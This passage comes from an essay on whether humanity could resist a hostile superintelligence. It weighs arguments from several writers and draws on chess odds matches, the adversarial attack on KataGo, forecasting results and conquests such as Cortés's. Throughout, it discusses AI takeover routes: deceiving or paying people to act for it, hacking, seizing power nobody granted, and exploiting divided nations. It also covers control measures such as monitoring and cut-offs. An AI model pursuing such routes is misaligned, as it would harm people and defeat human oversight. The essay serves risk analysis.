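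Buterin partly agrees with him. After describing personal AI defenders, he says this is what should happen, then asks whether it will. To improve the odds, he recommends slowing the development of superintelligence, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading AI capabilities widely enough that no single actor dominates. He would rather make everyone harder to attack ("armor the sheep") than hunt for attackers. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it's feasible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone would be impractical.

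In May 2026 Buterin was still promoting "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*). He also says that his arguments are speculative and become stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. They therefore carry less weight for anyone who expects it within a year or two.

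### Christiano's argument of 2022

Christiano made a similar point in June 2022, three years before Buterin. His post "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" criticised stories in which an AI suddenly overpowers humanity with nanotechnology. He argued that weaker AIs would come first, and that by the time any system could win that way, they would either have killed people by more boring means or have greatly advanced human research and development. In the second case, the attacker would face a civilisation far better equipped than today's.

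The argument assumes that AI abilities will arrive gradually and that people will use each new one in research. Both assumptions seem reasonable so far. But better research only helps if people turn it into working defences in time. In the same post, Christiano warned that the world would probably take years rather than decades to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable, with a real chance that it would take only months.

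His much gloomier estimates of 2026 are more compatible with his 2022 argument than they first appear. That argument always included the possibility of killing people "by more boring means", and most of the AI advantages in his 2026 lectures, such as hacking, are boring in this sense. He also now thinks superintelligence might arrive within a year, which would leave factories very little time to turn research into equipment.

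The 2022 argument is a good reason to doubt that a lone AI would ambush an unprepared world with nanotechnology, but it was not a prediction that a prepared world would win. To draw that conclusion, readers have to add a claim about how fast defences reach the people who need them, and Christiano himself doesn't seem to believe that claim now.

### Einstein's cat and the emus

Ceglowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, makes a more radical argument in his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He gives examples in which a clever creature fails to control a much simpler one.

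Ceglowski begins by imagining Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could have studied cats for his whole career and still not have persuaded one to get in. Ceglowski says the example is fair despite Hawking's disability, because an AI on a server would have no hands. His next example is Einstein, who could use his hands. If the cat refused, Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might resist him quite well.

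The direct reply is that Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat. An AI could likewise get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Talking fails on cats because they don't understand language, but people do, and they act every day on what they read. Einstein, like anyone else, could have got a cat into a carrier with a thick towel and some patience. And even if a cat can win a scuffle, people decide where most pet cats live and whether they can breed.

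Ceglowski is right, though, that a single clever mind with no tools or helpers can do surprisingly little, and it is fair to ask how fast a hostile AI could acquire both.

Ceglowski's best-known example involves whole groups of humans, and he treats it as a military defeat by birds. In late 1932, the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to Western Australia, where emus were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups and were very hard to hit, and the soldiers left without driving them from the fields.

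The Emu War was very small. The army sent one officer and two soldiers, with two machine guns and about 10,000 rounds, against about 20,000 emus. They claimed just under a thousand kills before the government gave up. The state then paid hunters a bounty instead, and they claimed more than 57,000 birds in six months of 1934. About a century earlier, hunters and settlers had wiped out the local emus on King Island and Kangaroo Island without an army. The mainland emus survived mainly because Australians wanted to protect their wheat, not exterminate the species. Their survival is therefore little evidence of how they would have fared against a determined opponent with a century to act.

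Scattering is still of some use to defenders. Machine guns work best on a crowd, so scattering made each bird harder to kill. Scattered humans would be harder to hunt down too, which matters more to whether an AI could kill everybody than to who would control the cities, power stations and farmland.

### Where human power comes from

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), who leads the research group AI Impacts, gives more careful reasons to doubt how much power intelligence brings. She disputes the common story that humans dominate other animals because each human is smarter. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of people discovered, saved and shared, and from institutions that let strangers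 cooperate.

So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to invent like a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest of them, working on it. Grace thinks people who expect one slightly superhuman AI to out-invent the world's weapons laboratories are wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

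An AI could be run as 100,000 copies. The smallest population estimated earlier using Karnofsky's method was about 320,000, enough to staff three Manhattan Projects. Grace acknowledges that a set of AIs that together outmatched a large number of people could make great progress. But most Manhattan Project workers built and operated enormous plants, and copies of a program can replace physicists much more easily than pipefitters, at least until there are plenty of capable robots.

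Grace notes another exception, which weakens her argument. In some fields, a group can do no more than its best member. If several people can solve level-nine mathematics problems but nobody can solve level ten, humanity as a whole can't either. The first AI to do it has slightly surpassed the best mathematician, and so all of human society. It therefore matters a great deal whether inventing weapons is more like mathematics or the Manhattan Project, and the answer probably varies with the weapon.

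She also asks how much room for improvement there is above human level. A fork is already about 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, and no amount of intelligence will make chaotic weather predictable very far ahead. But she says competition is different, because being a little better keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps fighting. A contest of attack and counter-invention is that kind of task, so this part of her argument helps the defenders less than it first seems to.

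Finally, Grace looks for signs that smarter creatures take control of less intelligent ones and finds few. She notes that elephants do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much, since the gap between the best and worst players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

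The evidence about human earnings has a different weakness. Clever people live under laws that stop them from taking what they want, and few of them are trying to seize power. A hostile AI would be trying, and the law might not restrain it. Elephants have nothing to gain by ruling gnats, but humans stood to gain land and ivory from elephants, and mostly got them.

Grace would say, correctly, that humans managed this through accumulated knowledge and cooperation. But an AI could draw on the same knowledge, and her best guess is that AIs would be better than people both at extracting useful information from it and at coordinating. On her account, humans would still have the power to grant or refuse access. An AI that can't own property, sign contracts or hold office may find it hard to turn its ideas into influence.

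Her essay is about systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", which is much less than a superintelligence. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Four months later she published "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", so she evidently did not take her own counterarguments as a reason to relax.

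### Keeping capable systems weak

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, based a policy on a similar idea. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they observe that modern humans have much the same brains as ancient ones, yet can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They conclude that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that writers on superintelligence often confuse it with intelligence.

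Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as a sequence in which AI systems become more capable, acquire power, and then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they want to keep capable systems from acquiring power. They would use ordinary methods from computer security and engineering, such as monitoring, audits, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the permissions its task requires. They also expect limits on what capability can achieve. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

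The distinction is useful because an AI could design a brilliant weapon and still lose if nobody had given it a laboratory. But the plan works only if people keep withholding power from systems that are more profitable with it. In *AI 2027*, the committee gladly gives Agent-5 more autonomy because its members want to beat China.

A capable system may also take power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Capability and power are hard to separate because breaking into computers is itself a capability.

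In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their disagreement with several of the people behind *AI 2027* in a joint essay, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's case thus depends partly on when such systems arrive, and it offers little reassurance to readers who expect them soon.

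### Where the predictions differ

Most of these arguments have consequences that someone could check, at least roughly, against games, history, biology or the record of AI so far. People who expect the AI to stay ahead and people who expect humans to hold their own should predict different things about the following:

1. **The value of superior skill.** If Yudkowsky is right, the better player should go on winning more as its skill grows, even in untidy fields such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains to level off near what trained people can already do.
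2. **The record of weaker sides.** Ceglowski's argument implies that simpler or weaker opponents often survive a determined campaign. His critics expect the survivors to be mostly those whose enemies barely tried.
3. **The speed of building defences.** Buterin expects fast technology to fill buildings with protective equipment within a few years. Yudkowsky expects people to leave most of it unbuilt until after a disaster.
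4. **Understanding a strange attack.** The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can come to understand anything that can be understood. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's idea of uncontainability expects attacks that people can't recognise in time.
5. **Computer security.** Buterin predicts that AI will eventually leave critical software with almost no exploitable flaws. Christiano counts hacking among the AI's main advantages.
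6. **Diseases and nuclear weapons.** Buterin thinks layered defences would make a clean biological victory unlikely, and Fearon thinks nuclear retaliation would survive. People on the other side expect a superintelligence to get around both, or to use a weapon that nobody has thought of.
7. **AI allies.** Buterin needs slightly weaker AIs that are loyal to their users. Kokotajlo expects the strongest systems to be misaligned together, and to produce whatever defensive technology people get.
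8. **The length of the contest.** Counter-inventions matter only if there are several rounds. In *AI 2027* there is one, and people learn of it when they start to die.

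## How much superior skill is worth in games and forecasting

Games are the easiest place to start measuring what superior skill is worth, because players have recorded millions of results under fixed rules. Games also show how large a handicap skill can overcome. A chess program that starts without its queen is slightly like an AI that starts a war with hardly any territory or weapons.

### The Elo formula

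Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Points scored for each point the weaker player scores |
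|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | about 3 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

Each further 400 points multiplies the last column by ten, so the weaker player's chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With a gap of 800 points and no draws, the weaker player has about an even chance of winning at least one game in seventy. This is of some use to a chess player, who can keep playing after a loss.

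The formula treats skill as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. It also assumes both players start with the same pieces.

### Chess without a queen

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. Volunteers have built versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen, a handicap chess players call "odds".

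The first knight-odds version used an ordinary Leela network, and the grandmaster David Navara beat it comfortably in March 2024. By December the developers had trained a network specially for odds games, and it beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives both scores and announces the first knight-odds match at a slow time control, against Benjamin, a former US champion. Benjamin won narrowly, according to the score quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

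Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs, reported on Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura drew at queen odds with very little time on the clock and lost at knight odds. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), he also lost with an extra rook, which he had expected to help more than it did.

Scores in the table are in points, with Leela's first. "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move.

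| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time for humans | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | Fast | 10 | 3–7 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Fast | 14 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 8 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 14–2 |
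| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 22–9 |

The last two rows come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The Jerusalem games are the more impressive result, because the humans had hours to think and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one home computer. Leela scored 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The Elo formula converts that score to a lead of 155 points, which puts Leela at the level of a human rated 2321. Top programs with all their pieces have ratings above 3500. Those ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones, but playing without a rook evidently lowers a program's rating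 by well over 1,000 points in slow games.

The most extreme results are from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games, with Leela starting without a queen and the human without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster and one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best player scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close.

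Still, a large enough handicap overcomes superior skill, especially when the humans have time to think. At rook odds, Leela performed at about 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games, so the extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points to its opponents. Kaufman suggested in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would have given Nakamura an even match at knight odds. Nakamura's 14–2 defeat corresponds to a gap of 338 points, and another member of the forum doubted that roughly three times as much thinking time could close it. For slow games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The world's best players are rated well above 2700, so they should win slow games with an extra knight.

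### How Leela wins from behind

Ordinary chess programs look for the move that does best against perfect replies. When a program is a knight down, every move loses against perfect replies, so a deep search only finds the move that delays defeat the longest. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that his team therefore limits Leela's search to little more than a strong human could see. Leela can then try a move that a perfect opponent would refute but a human probably wouldn't. It examined 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, which the team raised to 30,000 during the Benjamin match, and only 800 at queen odds.

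According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the developers trained the odds networks against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players. Much of Leela's success thus comes from practice against human-like mistakes. The change between the Navara and Liang matches also supports this, since Leela was already far stronger than any human in normal chess when it lost to Navara. A hostile AI could read about every mistake that generals have made, but practising against a million imitation generals to learn which tricks work would be much harder.

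Leela also avoids exchanging pieces, because being one piece behind matters less when there are many pieces on the board. The humans who beat it in Jerusalem traded pieces to reach endgames they knew how to win. They had to play very precisely. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent on the accuracy measure of Lichess, the site that hosted the games, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

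If war is at all like this, people with a large material lead should prefer crude measures that leave little room for skill, such as switching off data centres, although that would harm them a lot too.

### Finding an answer by losing a lot

Some players improved against Leela with practice. Xiong lost on his first day but later won the prize, and he said his earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped. A Lichess player called ArnieChipmunk describes a more methodical approach in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*. He noticed that Leela didn't avoid sharp, well-known openings, so he kept starting games until it entered the Philidor Countergambit, an opening with a terrible reputation that he had studied closely. Leela then followed an old line with a rook sacrifice that the nineteenth-century champion Paul Morphy had invented. ArnieChipmunk needed several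 attempts to reach the position he wanted and win.

Others learned much less. Blass found that one international master had won two of his last 177 games at knight odds and lost 169. Kaufman mentions a strong grandmaster who needed nearly forty blitz games to win one. These players could try as often as they liked, and each defeat took only a few minutes.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2019 with OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April it beat the reigning world champions in both games of a match. OpenAI then let the public play against it online for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 900 Elo points over its average opponent. But its 42 losses were to just 29 teams, so some teams must have beaten it more than once.

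OpenAI Five was not learning during those four days, so a tactic that beat it on Friday was likely to work on Sunday. Later that year, OpenAI reported that a retrained version, called Rerun, won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. OpenAI held no similar public event for Rerun, so nobody knows whether the teams that beat the original could have beaten Rerun with the same tactics or would have had to find new ones.

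### The blind spot in KataGo

Go is the best evidence that a much weaker player can find a lasting way to beat a stronger one. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

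The researchers trained the attacking program on a huge number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When choosing its moves, the attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that method and trained the attacker again, and it found a better one. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

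The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is more than KataGo needed to beat the best humans. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions a move. These results contradict the assumption that skill is a single number, because the attacker beat KataGo but was so bad at ordinary Go that it lost to amateurs, and KataGo would beat any amateur who didn't know the attacker's trick.

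One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Whether the repairs held

KataGo's developers began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games with a slightly different version of the trick.

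Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs thoroughly:

- **More practice on ring positions.** A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's network of December 2023. KataGo's developer added that attack to the practice positions, and another new attacker won 56 per cent against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. A third attacker won 91 per cent against the December network without using a ring, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.
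- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker it had trained against. The attacker made for it still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions a move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
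- **A different kind of neural network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged groups of stones by a local method that failed on large rings. The researchers built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a design that does not process the board in the same local way. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained attacker.

The third test makes KataGo's network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. Both sides then share a blind spot, so neither exploits it, and the program may never learn to judge rings properly.

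The nine rounds are close to a laboratory version of the countermeasure loop, and the side that was far better at Go did not win. The defender could easily learn to block any one known attack, but it did not learn the general idea behind the attack. Human beginners can learn to defend against all the ring attacks from a short explanation.

People can take only limited comfort from KataGo's defeats, because KataGo doesn't analyze its losses. A superintelligence that lost a battle could presumably study the loss, work out the general weakness and look for others like it. KataGo shows that enormous skill can exist alongside a stupid blind spot, and a real AI might have such blind spots too. But people found KataGo's by playing against a frozen copy as often as they liked, and a hostile AI would have good reason to stop them from getting such a copy.

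The result also raises a concern for defenders who plan to rely on AI. Their systems could have blind spots too, which the hostile AI would look for.

### Opponents that learn

None of these programs learned during the contest. Leela's developers adjusted it occasionally, and KataGo's developers released repaired versions, but between updates a trick that had worked once would usually work again.

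Suppose people need N games to find a winning trick, and the AI then needs M games to learn to counter it. If people win those M games and lose all the others, they win about M/(N + M) of the games over many tricks. A frozen program never learns to counter the trick, so people can eventually win nearly every game against it. If finding a trick takes forty games, as the first win did for Kaufman's grandmaster, and the AI learns to counter it after five, people win 11 per cent. If the AI learns from a single defeat, they win about 2 per cent.

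Here the roles in the countermeasure loop are reversed, and the AI has to notice and answer a surprise. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs use defences that update during play. A superintelligence would very probably learn during a war, so the wins against frozen programs are better evidence about whether people could surprise it once than about whether they could keep beating it.

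### Pinball and the limits of planning

Better players also gain less when nobody can see far ahead. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts gives an example in his 2023 essay "You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball". When a ball bounces between round bumpers, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. It is then about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper, so nobody can tell where the ball will go next.

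More precision hardly helps. The number of predictable bounces is

log(D/u) / log 5,

where D is the size of the bumpers and u is the starting uncertainty. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately adds only about four bounces. If wars, economies and politics contain enough of this kind of chaos, a superintelligence would soon reach a limit on prediction too.

However, good pinball players don't need to predict twelve bounces, because they can wait until the ball comes near a flipper and hit it again. Chaos is a much bigger problem for someone who can't adjust a plan after launching it than for someone who can watch and correct it. It therefore seems likely to hinder a secret plot that depends on many people reacting as expected over several years more than an AI steering drones minute by minute.

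The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in their 2022 essay "AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing '3-dimensional chess'". They accept that AI will far outperform humans at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, but argue that chaos and missing information reduce the benefit of extra thinking over longer periods. In their view, people can use short-horizon AI systems as tools and keep the long-term decisions for themselves, so an AI with long-term goals would have no great advantage over a human leader with such tools.

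The weakest step in Barak and Edelman's argument is the one from long plans to long-term success, because an AI might not need a long plan. When Leela starts a rook down, it creates problems for its opponent and wins back material a little at a time until it is ahead, without calculating all the way to checkmate. A series of short-term advantages can decide a long contest if each one leaves the AI stronger for the next. The argument also depends on the humans' tools being loyal and nearly as good as the attacker's own short-term abilities.

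### AI in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test how well AI can predict real-world events. They usually grade each forecast with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

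On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model scored 0.101 in October 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, scored 0.081, and lower scores are better. The institute extended the trend and expected the models to catch up around late 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the seasonal cups on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in summer 2025 and fourth in the autumn cup, whose results came out in early 2026.

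By the start of 2026, machines had thus nearly matched the best human forecasters, but they had nothing like the lead that chess programs have over human players. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at such questions. It fits Yudkowsky's view equally well, since any system that surpasses humans must first reach their level, as chess programs once did. Results from after the machines catch up would separate the two views. If their scores then barely improve for years while their other abilities grow, chaos is probably the reason.

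Forecasting tournaments are an incomplete guide to conflict, because entrants predict events they cannot influence, while an attacker can choose actions whose results are easy to predict. Nobody can forecast next month's weather in detail, but someone who cuts a power line can be fairly sure the lights will go out.

### How far a war is like a game

A material handicap probably matters more in war than in chess. At rook odds, Leela starts with seven of its eight pieces and all its pawns, while an AI without factories or robots might start with almost nothing that could hurt anyone. Leela also gets to reply to every human move, whereas people who find a hostile AI early could keep acting against it before it is ready to respond.

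Other differences help the AI. Chess players see the whole board and know the game has started, but people might not know they had an enemy. The rules of chess prevent Leela from inventing new pieces or taking control of its opponent's, while an AI might invent new technology or persuade people to help it. Leela's opponents do much better with more time to think, and an AI could try to attack in ways that give people very little time.

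The largest difference between these games and a war is that Xiong, ArnieChipmunk and the Dota teams could lose and play again while they looked for something that worked. People fighting an AI could learn the same way only from defeats they survived.

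## How weaker sides have fared in history and nature

Peoples and species that meet a much stronger rival usually do badly at first, and only some survive long enough to learn from their defeats. People who expect an AI to win often cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas, while those who expect humans to hold out can point to guerrillas, bacteria and Ceglowski's example of the emus.

### Cortés and Pizarro

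Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés captured the city in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months.

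Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks Spanish technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Spaniards' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, but neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had dealt with such invaders before. No AI would have practice at taking over a world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that.

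Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process" in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them to win a bigger one. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

The Aztec and Inca empires both adapted to the Spaniards. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, and later planted stakes in the lake to trap his boats. In Peru, Manco Inca rebelled after the Spaniards put him on the throne as a puppet. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, often by ambushing them in mountain gorges where horses were little use. But he couldn't retake the capital, and the last Inca resistance ended in 1572.

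One objection to Kokotajlo's reading is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege and killed the new Aztec emperor, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during a plague and a civil war. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from plague. But Afonso had better ships than his enemies, and he wanted ports, not empires. His success shows that a small force can take control of a trade route, but not that it can rule the people at either end.

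Another objection is that the Spaniards did not conquer Mexico by themselves. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that many peoples in the region were hostile to each other and were looking for allies, especially against the strongest local power. The Spaniards left most native power structures in place and took a very long time to gain direct control. On this view, the fall of Tenochtitlan was largely a war between Mexican peoples, which the Spaniards later turned to their advantage.

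This makes Cortés a poor example of 500 clever men beating an empire. But his conquest is a more worrying precedent for AI than the heroic version, because the modern world is also divided and an AI could offer to help one country against another. People today do have one advantage over the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, because they can learn from how that alliance turned out.

Fighting among the Spanish did not save the Aztecs. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. *AI 2027* describes rival AIs making a deal, but rivals might also fight each other and still end up ruling people. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* extends the comparison to several AIs and includes the caveat that the comparison depends on assumptions that may not hold, including that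 some AIs would expect to grow weaker relative to others.

### The Mapuche and the Ethiopians

When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Spain had a much bigger failure in Chile, where its soldiers invaded Mapuche lands around 1550 with the same horses, steel and guns that had worked elsewhere. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had worked in the stables of the Spanish commander Pedro de Valdivia, escaped and taught his people what he had learned there. In December 1553 he led an attack that destroyed Valdivia's force, and the Mapuche captured and killed Valdivia.

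The Mapuche used firearms in battle by 1558, and by the mid-1580s their cavalry could stop supplies from reaching a Spanish fort. In 1598 they ambushed and killed the governor of Chile, and over the next six years they destroyed seven Spanish towns. Spain eventually settled for a frontier along the Bío Bío River. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army, with modern rifles and the telegraph, conquered them between 1861 and 1883.

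Smallpox and famine hit the Mapuche too, so disease can't fully explain why the Aztecs and Incas fell and the Mapuche didn't. A more likely reason is that the Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap. They elected a leader for each war, and when the Spaniards killed one, they elected another. They also had about fifty years to learn how to fight the Spaniards, compared with two for the Aztecs.

Unlike the Mapuche, who captured European equipment, Ethiopia bought it. Emperor Menelik II spent years importing rifles from Europe, including some from Italy, before Italy invaded. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, he had between 73,000 and 100,000 troops against an Italian force of 14,500 to 17,800. The Ethiopians killed about 6,000 of the invaders and captured nearly 4,000 more. Menelik's advantage of at least four to one would have mattered much less if his men had carried only spears. The Italian government fell,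 and its successor made peace.

Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and conquered Ethiopia within a year. Ethiopia had closed the weapons gap of 1896 by copying, but now it had few planes and little defence against gas, and it could neither make nor easily buy Italy's new weapons.

### Unequal wars since 1800

Single cases prove little, because anyone can find one that suits them. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, collected 197 unequal wars that began between 1800 and 1998. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. One side counts as strong if half its power is at least five times the other's:

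(population × forces of the strong side) / 2 ≥ 5 × (population × forces of the weak side).

He halves the strong side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. The data use a threshold of five to one, though an early footnote puts it at ten to one. This threshold is much lower than it sounds, because a country with a little over three times as many people and three times as many soldiers as its enemy meets it. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

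Weak sides won nearly 30 per cent of these wars, if stalemates and unfinished wars count as losses for the strong side, and they won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft explains the pattern by how the two sides fought. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect approach tries to destroy its will to fight. Weak defenders do this through guerrilla war, and strong attackers do it through what he calls barbarism, chiefly violence against civilians.

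| How the sides fought | Wars | Strong side won | Weak side won or held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 148 | 76% | 24% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 37% | 63% |

When both sides use the same approach, nothing reduces the strong side's advantage, and it tends to win quickly. When they use opposite approaches, the war lasts longer, 4.86 years on average instead of 2.69. Leaders of the strong side, who expected an easy victory, then have to escalate or look incompetent, and eventually the public or rival politicians make them stop. Arreguín-Toft takes this last step from the political scientist Andrew Mack, who argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake. Arreguín-Toft adds that the strong side's will matters only if something delays its victory. In his account, American forces had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the war went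 on for another four years and the public turned against it.

The 63 per cent figure is less solid than it looks, because it comes from just 14 wars out of 22. (He treats Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches in his text but not in his appendix. Counting it as one would raise the figure to 65 per cent.) His appendix also lists 36 wars in which the weak side won or held out while fighting the same way as its opponent. Choosing the opposite approach may well improve a weak side's chances, but most weak sides that succeeded did so without it.

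A bigger problem with applying these data to AI is that they measure strength by numbers of people and soldiers and leave out technology. Arreguín-Toft codes the Second Opium War as a defeat for the strong side. Britain and France won that war, so the strong side must have been China. Japan's victory over China in 1895 also counts as a win for the weak. By this measure Cortés was the weak side, and so is an AI with a few thousand robots. So in some of the wars the "weak" won, better weapons and organisation beat larger numbers, which is what people who fear AI expect.

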